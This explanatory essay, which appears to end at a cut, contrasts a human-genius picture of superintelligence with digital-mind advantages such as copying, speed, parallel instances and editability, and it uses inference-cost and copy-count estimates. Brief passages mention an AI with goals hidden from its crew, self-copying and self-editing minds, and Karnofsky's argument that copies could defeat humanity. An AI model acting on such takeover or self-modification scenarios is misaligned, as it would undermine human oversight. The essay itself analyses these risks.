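# Digital-mind advantages that a human-genius picture of superintelligence leaves out

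## What does picturing superintelligence as a human genius leave out?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted human beings. Most people who use the word now mean artificial intelligence (AI), but they tend to imagine a person, often Einstein, with far more intellect than anyone alive but still only one mind, in one body and one place, with one lifetime. This human-genius picture may be a fair guide to how clever such a system could be, but it leaves out much else, because an AI system is software. Whoever runs a program can do things to it that nobody can do to a person: duplicate it, move it to a faster machine, run ten thousand copies at once, save it and later go back to the saved version, or change its parts.

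A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The term concerns what such a mind can do and does not imply that it is conscious. In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson was already working out how minds that can be copied would affect wages. For a long time no such machines existed, but companies now sell AI systems with some of the properties of digital minds, so readers can compare the old claims with working software.

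### Where the picture comes from

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced the idea of an artificial superintelligence to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and to I.J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965. Wilks's example from science fiction is HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, a single machine that was good at everything and had a goal unknown to the crew. Early definitions also started from people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, "including scientific creativity ..." (quoted in an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala). The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction, describes the superhuman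 machines that arrive in an imagined 2066 as "far smarter than Einstein".

The habit may have a psychological cause. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites work by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil finding that people treat the capabilities of God and other non-human minds as if they were human, even after being explicitly told to stop. Sotala's explanation is that guessing what other people believed and wanted mattered enormously to our ancestors, so humans probably evolved a good deal of mental machinery for it, and the only minds they used it on were human.

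In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used a drawing to challenge the idea of Einstein as the upper end of intelligence. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thought relevant to AI, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some small genetic differences in the tuning, while both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee.

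Yudkowsky wanted to correct the mistake of treating the human range of intelligence as most of the possible range. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, had noticed that some academics seemed to space their examples evenly, from mouse through college professor and "transhuman" up to Einstein. When Yudkowsky showed his own scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky, who had a Jupiter-sized computer in mind for that end, was speechless. Bostrom later used the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to illustrate how large the advantages of digital minds might be, as Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

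The scale corrects a belief about how far apart minds are, but it still shows superintelligence as a single mind further along a line than Einstein. (Whether intelligence lies on one line at all is a separate dispute.) Yudkowsky had run into this difficulty in his previous essay, where he wrote about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades. He explained that if he had instead described one superintelligence in a box, looking through a webcam, readers would have imagined a ghost that knew only what someone had told it.

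### From a brain to a file

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which differ from people in more than cleverness. Each is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps determined by numbers called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training then rewards useful answers. The developer ends up with a file of weights that contains everything the network has learned.

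Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step the computer takes the tokens so far and the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | tokens so far, weights)

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at one time. The weights usually stay fixed during this process, so a running model consists of the file of weights and the text in its context window.

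A copy is a duplicate of a model's weights and can do whatever the original can do. An instance is one running process, with its own task and its own recent text. A thousand instances can run from the same weights. They all share what the model learned in training, but not the text each has processed since it started.

In a brain there is no such division. What a physicist has learned sits in the connections of the tissue that does her thinking, and nobody knows how to read it off and put it into another head. Weights will load on any suitable computer. Most of what the human-genius picture omits follows from that:

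- **Speed.** A better machine runs the same weights faster.
- **Copying.** Duplicating a mind takes about as long as moving a large file, and a saved version does not age.
- **Parallel instances.** One training run serves as many simultaneous workers as the hardware will carry.
- **Recall.** Software can store text and reload it exactly.
- **Weight sharing.** Since learning takes the form of numbers, an operator can try to combine the weights, or the weight changes, of two copies and so pass on what one has learned without any teaching.
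- **Self-modification.** An AI system with the right access can change its own instructions, tools, code or weights, or help to build its successor.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, and EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* define them much as he does. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking.

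The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* describe three forms of superintelligence. To a speed superintelligence, the outside world would seem very slow. A collective superintelligence does best on work that splits into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom says that the forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is suited to, but share the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks found this conclusion odd and asked why a vast increase in speed should produce any leap in quality.

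Ordinary institutions already have some collective intelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, from the introductory AI safety site AISafety.info, says companies are closest to the collective form of superintelligence but notes that Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any present human group.

Under these definitions, the human-genius picture describes quality superintelligence in a single mind. Anyone who relies on it will look for danger or benefit in the depth of that mind's insight, and may overlook a system of fairly ordinary ability that thinks much faster than a person or runs in a great many places.

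### The two standard lists

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints ten advantages from Bostrom's book, five in hardware and five in software. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, which limits how large a brain can grow while still working as one unit; computer parts can exchange signals at the speed of light. A skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory holds only four or five items. The software advantages come from what someone can do to a mind once it is a program, such as letting copies share memories. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program synchronising their databases often enough that each knows everything any of them learned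 in the previous hour.

Sotala's survey came two years earlier and has four categories: hardware advantages, self-improvement advantages, co-operative advantages, and human handicaps, meaning the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack. He also distinguishes intelligence from optimization power, a distinction that the human-genius picture blurs. He adopts a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and notes that people usually use the word to refer to mental faculties. Optimization power is the agent's general ability to achieve its goals by any means, so it also depends on allies and resources. A thousand copies of a mind would each be only as intelligent as the original, but together they may have much more optimization power.

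The table sorts both lists under the six properties.

| Property | Bostrom's ten, from AI Impacts | Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Superior serial power |
| Copying | Duplicability | Copyability |
| Parallel instances | Number of computational elements; goal coordination | Increased parallel power; perfect co-operation; superior communication |
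| Recall | Storage capacity | Increased memory |
| Weight sharing | Memory sharing | Transfer of skills |
| Self-modification | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms | Improving algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation |
| None of the six | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Human handicaps |

Some of the sorting is rough. Extra computing elements can support more minds or make one mind bigger, and AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* notes that the line between a very well-coordinated group and one large system is blurry. "Weight sharing" is also a modern label. Bostrom wrote about swapping data files and Sotala about self-contained skill modules, and neither had language models in mind. Both wrote a lot about uploads, which are hypothetical minds that began as human brains and run as software.

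The advantages in the table also depend on different conditions. Sotala says that copying needs only enough hardware, while nearly all the advantages outside hardware depend on how easily someone can understand and modify a mind. If general intelligence turns out to be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks, with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow and hard. That makes the lower rows less certain than the upper ones. Anyone who has a mind's weights can change them, but knowing which to change, and what else will change as a result, is a research problem. Bostrom has a similar reservation about memory sharing. It needs a common format, so some pairs of machine minds could not do it, and neither could the first uploads.

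Doubts about the quality of machine intelligence do less to undermine the advantages in the upper rows. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity that human intelligence may also face. Computers might then end up as smart as people, with quick access to far more knowledge, which Bengio thought "very different from the super-intelligence notion". But a machine of human quality would still be a file that its owner could duplicate.

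### From one genius to a country of them

Several informed writers already describe superintelligence as more than a single genius. *Human-level is not the limit* runs through a list much like Bostrom's and concludes that comparing an advanced AI system to one human genius eventually becomes wrong. It would be "more like a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses", perfectly coordinated and sharing information instantly. The article argues that we should expect many instances at once because training a model takes so much computing power that the same hardware can afterwards run huge numbers of copies. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, keeps the word "geniuses" but describes them as thinking tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleeping, copying themselves and trading experiences.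 The page presents this as what physics permits, and nobody has built anything close to it.

The best-known revision is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats his definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has all the tools of a person who works through a computer, and it can carry out tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down.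 These instances can work on unrelated tasks or together.

Amodei then uses the country as a thought experiment. He supposes that about 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks a national security adviser should worry about the country's own intentions, its use by terrorists, its use by a dictator or a company to seize power, the economic shock, and the indirect effects of so much rapid change. A lone genius would hardly raise concerns about mass unemployment or military dominance, which arise from the country's numbers and speed.

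Other critics reject the single-mind picture for a different reason. The economist Glen Weyl, in a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that the usual image of one autonomous machine leads engineers to build AI badly. In *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) object to "singular" thinking about AI, citing research that suggests large, complex and diverse groups typically make the most intellectual progress. Amodei's country might lack that diversity, because its inhabitants could all be copies of one model.

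### What the country still leaves out

Amodei's slogan, which pictures the instances as citizens of a country, leaves out several details of his definition. One is that developers might fine-tune different groups of instances, training them further so that they become especially good at particular tasks.

People cannot merge their minds, and they learn from one another by talking, reading and going to school. In Amodei's country of geniuses, the copies work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Bostrom's billion synchronised copies have no human counterpart, and neither do Sotala's skill modules, which one mind masters and all the others then install. How far present models can do any of this is an empirical question, but a reader who pictures only a country of geniuses may not think to ask it.

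An operator who has saved the weights and text of an instance can restart it from that point as many times as they like and give each restart a different message. Nobody can return a human to an earlier state in this way. Sotala relays an example from Shulman in which someone copies an upload while it is rested and eager, lets it work until it tires, then deletes it and loads the rested version again. A workforce run this way would never have to work through fatigue.

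The third omission is that digital minds can be edited. Governments can educate and punish people, but they cannot edit their minds directly. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself with small alterations, tests them at length and deletes those that did not improve. The only human equivalent is natural selection, which is much slower and has no aim.

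A population of digital workers can also grow or shrink much faster than a human one. A human worker takes nine months of gestation and two or three decades to grow up, and Sotala put the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. The number of digital workers depends mainly on hardware. It could double when a new datacenter opens, drop to zero when the operator stops the servers, and return to its old level the next day with the weights intact.

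The image of a country may also lead readers to assume a human range of opinion, with dissenters and whistleblowers, even though Amodei admits that his analogy is imperfect and that the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. Fifty million people have had different upbringings and disagree with one another, whereas instances of one model share the same training. Readers may also assume that the instances accumulate experience as people do. A scientist who spends a year on a problem ends the year knowing more, but an instance with fixed weights keeps what it has learned only while the text stays in its context window, unless someone saves the text or uses it for further training.

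## How much faster than a person can a digital mind think?

By Bostrom's figures, microprocessors are ten million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by that much would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

No AI system comes near this, because a thought requires far more work than a processor can do in one clock cycle. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per weight to produce one token, so a model that uses 50 billion weights does about 100 billion operations. A 2 GHz processor that did one operation per cycle would need about 50 seconds for each token. AI chips are much faster only because they do enormous numbers of operations at once. The brain also works in parallel, so comparing one neuron with one processor leaves out the parallel work on both sides.

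In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom draws a narrower conclusion about serial speed, which is how fast one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the one before. He estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most a hundred or so operations in sequence, so the brain is bad at calculations that need a long series of quick steps. He expected computers to have their advantage in those calculations.

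Counting sequential steps gives a much smaller ratio than ten million. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a Llama model (Meta's family of open models) with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and each layer typically does four large matrix multiplications in sequence, which makes about 320 steps per token. At 150 tokens a second, about the best that ordinary AI chips managed for such a model in 2024, the model takes 48,000 steps a second, perhaps 500 times as many as the brain. The comparison is rough because a matrix multiplication is very different from the firing of a neuron.

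### Why memory limits speed

A model cannot start on the next token until it has the last one, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from its memory again. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and engineers call these the active weights. If a single chip runs the model, then

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

where memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, running a model with 50 gigabytes of active weights, can produce at most 8,000 / 50 = 160 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic power would not raise this limit. Storing each weight in half as many bytes would double it, at some risk to quality.

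Developers have several ways around the limit. One is to split the weights across many chips, so that each chip reads only its share. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. In the simpler of Erdil's two models,

time per token = network delay + bytes of active weights / (number of chips × memory bandwidth)

and the network delay grows with the number of chips. Beyond some point, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil calculates that the best number is 26, which gives at most 234 tokens a second. He concludes that for companies serving models at scale, the delay between chips matters more than memory bandwidth. His model also implies that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's measurements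 on its PaLM models fit this well. The best time per token rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds as the models grew from 8 billion to 540 billion weights.

Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so its chips read the weights once for several tokens. A statistical test determines which guesses to keep, so that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

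The chip company Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory built in. Cerebras (2026) gives the bandwidth of its newest wafer as 43.2 petabytes a second, more than 5,000 times the figure in the example above. At that rate, a chip could read 50 gigabytes of data more than 800,000 times a second. The company claims a little over 4,400 tokens a second on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so other delays evidently limit the speed once memory is this fast.

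### Fast for one user or cheap for many

After a chip fetches the weights, it can apply them to many users' requests at once. By Erdil's formula, a single H100 with two bytes per weight can batch about 300 requests before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Up to that number, if the texts are short, adding users does not slow the others down.

The trade-off appears when many chips share the work, because each request adds network traffic. A company that wants high speed for each user has to run small batches on many chips. In Erdil's fuller model, eight H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B for 58 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed he finds for Llama is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips working on one request. At his rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $220 per million tokens, roughly 170 times as much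 for twice the speed.

Few customers would buy speed on those terms, and the options actually sold are much less extreme. The documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, lists a fast mode for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed. Jobs that can wait cost half the standard rate. An operator with a fixed number of chips can therefore choose between running a few fast instances and many slower ones.

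### Speeds in 2026

A rate of 100 tokens a second is about 4,500 words a minute. If ordinary speech is about 150 words a minute, that is 30 times as fast as talking.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second. OpenAI released that model in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* has since ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent. Special hardware can run a leading model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a limited preview of a service that runs the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Smaller models go faster still. The newsletter article *Cerebras* reports over 1,000 tokens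 a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a light model for programming.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech | Who gives the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 2,430 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,750 | 225 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 45,000 | 300 | *Cerebras* |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras hardware | over 4,400 | 198,000 | 1,320 | Cerebras |

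Only the first of these speeds comes from an outside tester. The others originate with companies that sell the chips or the service.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the same essay later says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans". Current systems already reach both ranges when speed is measured in words per minute.

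### Why words per minute mislead

A model that produces words 16 times as fast as a person speaks does not therefore think 16 times as fast. People reach many conclusions without putting them into words, while a language model has to write out most of a long line of reasoning. A model may also write pages of false starts, which still count towards its output speed.

Models differ in how much they need to write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its index of intelligence tests, but Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. If both produced tokens at the same rate, Fable would take almost three times as long to reach the same score.

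The time a model takes to finish a task is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, takes an average of 19.1 minutes per index task, compared with a median of 12.5 minutes for similar models. The user waits 208 seconds before the answer begins. At 54 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 11,000 tokens of reasoning, or more than 8,000 words. A fair comparison with a person would time both on the same task, done to the same standard, and the ratio would vary widely between tasks.

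A model also reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a document in parallel. Very long inputs still cause delays. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the time before the first token of output with reasoning switched off. For two GPT-5.6 models, each additional stretch of input added more delay than the last, while for two Claude models the added delay stayed nearly constant. Long texts also slow down writing, because the chip has to read stored results for all the earlier tokens as well as the weights.

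Even a small lead in speed can matter. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

### Problems that need one step after another

Many problems can be split into parts that different workers do at the same time, but for those that can't, the speed of a single line of thought matters most. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

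They make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations arranged in layers. A problem of size N counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with the number of layers growing no faster than a power of log N and the width no faster than a power of N. For an input of a million items, log N is about 20, so the circuit might need 20 layers, or 400 (20 squared), but far fewer than a million. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, though nobody has proved it.

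One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. No one knows a general shortcut for finding a cell's state many steps later. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that predicting colliding particles, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial as well. They add that their argument concerns the hardest cases, so a parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

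Today's language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, so they cannot solve large serial problems while producing a single token. They can solve them by writing down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token goes back in as input, so the next pass through the layers starts from the result of the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T steps of this kind can solve any problem that a circuit of T operations can solve. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result is the input to the next calculation, and transformers with few layers gained the most.

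Many short chains of reasoning are a poor substitute for one long chain on such problems. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a theorem about finding which of two target points in a network is connected to a given starting point. One chain can find the answer if its length grows with the problem. A majority vote among chains of fixed, short length does little better than a coin toss as the network grows, unless the number of chains grows faster than any power of the network's size. This is an extreme case, because real systems can run each parallel attempt for a long time, but it shows why faster serial thinking can be worth more than additional thinkers.

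### When longer reasoning stops helping

Extra reasoning steps help only while a problem still needs them. Liu and colleagues note that for some very hard problems, the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, and a longer chain of thought makes little difference. No amount of reasoning can supply a missing fact, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run.

Some kinds of repetition add no serial depth. Diffusion models, which include many image generators, start from random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a standard fixed-depth network cannot solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited rounds. They connect this to experiments in which more rounds stopped improving the results.

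Errors also accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, an unchecked chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. A model that checks its work can do much better, but checking takes time and may also go wrong. Writing more text therefore doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In tests of programming agents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using a third of the tokens.

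The context window also limits how long an instance can think before it has to drop or summarise some of its earlier text. GPT-6 Astra has a window of one million tokens, which it would fill in about five hours at 54 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, a window of that size would fill in 22 minutes.

### The speed explosion

Some writers have argued that the speed of digital minds would feed on itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the speed explosion and credits the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that AI systems of human ability take over the research. After two years their computers are twice as fast. The AI systems now do two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months.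 Yudkowsky put it in this form in 1996. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the number of doublings within those four years is infinite.

Chalmers keeps this separate from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. He accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but believes human thought is probably far from the physical limit, so machine minds could still become much faster than ours. He also reports that Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

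The first doubtful premise is the regular doubling. Gains have been much smaller for a single line of thought on a large language model. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B can generate at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 chip, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a rise of 45% over two generations. Newer chips have improved mostly by doing more work in parallel. Unusual designs can still bring larger jumps, and Cerebras describes its newest system as up to twice as fast as the one before.

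The series also assumes that all the work speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of building and testing chips, and faster minds shorten only the thinking. The second doubling then takes 15 months, the third takes ten and a half, and no doubling ever takes less than six. Computers would eventually double in speed about twice a year, which is still extraordinarily fast, but infinitely many doublings would no longer fit into a finite time. Sotala mentions the time needed to build computers as a possible bottleneck of this kind. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any job that includes waiting.

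Much ordinary computer work also involves waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. Nakamura (2026) describes in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down a bug in a graphics driver with help from an AI system. The fix was one line long, but finding it took 24 test patches and 18 restarts of the operating system. Generating tokens faster would have sped up writing the patches but not the restarts.

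OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast mode they are moving towards several rounds during a working day. This is a real acceleration, though the account comes from the company selling the service. It is also less than the 14-fold increase in token speed might suggest, because the experiments themselves take time to run. When OpenAI's engineers use the same mode to deal with system failures, they remain responsible for judgment and deployment, so the model still has to wait for their decisions.

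## How many copies can run at once, and how much more do they get done?

Once a developer has trained a model, it pays only for the hardware to run a thousand more instances, because they all use the same weights. Human experts have to be trained individually, so a country that needs a thousand more heart surgeons pays about as much to train the last as the first.

Training takes so much computation because a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Each token of training text requires about six arithmetic operations per weight: two to run the model forwards and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Once trained, the model needs only about two per weight to produce a token. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as producing 45 trillion. Epoch AI assumes that a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day of reading, thinking and writing.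 At that rate, 45 trillion tokens would be about 750,000 years of work. Real hardware would produce fewer tokens because memory limits how fast it can generate them.

Instances on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each needs memory for its own text. As a rough upper limit,

instances at once ≤ (total memory − memory for the weights) / memory for one instance's text

Suppose a rack of chips has 20 terabytes of memory and the model's weights fill one terabyte. If each instance's text takes up 10 gigabytes, the rack has room for 1,900 instances. The memory limit matters most for agents, instances that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. They build up long texts, so fewer of them fit.

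### Karnofsky's 300 million

The simplest way to estimate how many copies could run is to divide:

number of instances = computing power available / computing power per instance

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, applies this to the first AI system that can do whatever a person can do from a computer. Karnofsky took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that such a system might need. He assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP a second. A footnote gives the division:

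10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

The computing power used to train the system could run it for about 300 million years in total. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, and compares the number of copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He uses the figure to argue that AI systems with only human-level ability could defeat humanity.

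The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the hardware did the 10^30 training operations in 100 days, it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Running them for 100 days would take as much computing as the training did.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky chose them to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger population. The estimate also assumes that the owner uses the whole training cluster to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds this assumption odd and expects cloud providers to use most of their computing power to serve customers. A company trying to improve its system would also want the cluster to run experiments and train the next model. Karnofsky still expects the population to grow, because the copies could earn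 money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

### Seven million workers at OpenAI

By 2025 there were working models to count. In October of that year, Epoch AI asked how many people OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that its GPT-5 model was already able to do:

workers = tokens the company produces in a day / tokens needed for one person's day of work

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number and length of ChatGPT messages, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

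Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work is much harder. Epoch AI first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

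Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The "tens of millions of workers" also mentioned in the article are people whose jobs might change if AI learned to do much of what software engineers and other remote workers do. More people could be affected than there are digital workers because AI is much cheaper on the tasks it can do. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100.

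The estimate of 7 million employees measures how much work OpenAI's hardware could support in 2025, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have actually replaced 7 million employees. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each instance had needed the same computing power throughout, the number of instances OpenAI could run would have grown about 17-fold in those two years.

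### Agents on the chips of 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run at once across the whole world rather than at one company. They base the estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, because its supply limits how many of those chips manufacturers can make. They use the memory shipments expected between 2025 and 2027 to calculate the number of chips, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents, and multiply it by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models.

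These agents can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye equate the agents' hours with those of 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, so a leading model needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware per agent.

No single developer would have all these chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer with a quarter of the 2027 hardware could run 8 to 43 million agents if it used the hardware for nothing else. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

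The number of agents per chip is also uncertain. A test by Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can sustain at a fixed standard of service. At the lowest standard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens a second and 95% must start to receive an answer within ten seconds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's own results on this test were 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per older H200 chip, a 41-fold difference.

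Epoch AI's model of chip performance gives a much smaller figure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article about the model, puts the GB300 at eight times the H200's capacity. In a check on the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated. Uncertainty about chip performance alone could easily make an estimate of the number of AI agents in the world wrong by a factor of several.

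Inference capacity has been growing faster than raw arithmetic power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing, a low-precision arithmetic that AI chips use. But the Russian article reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth, because the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, the next generation has about 2.2 times the capacity per chip.

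### Why the estimates disagree

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million superintelligent copies on 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed, so together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

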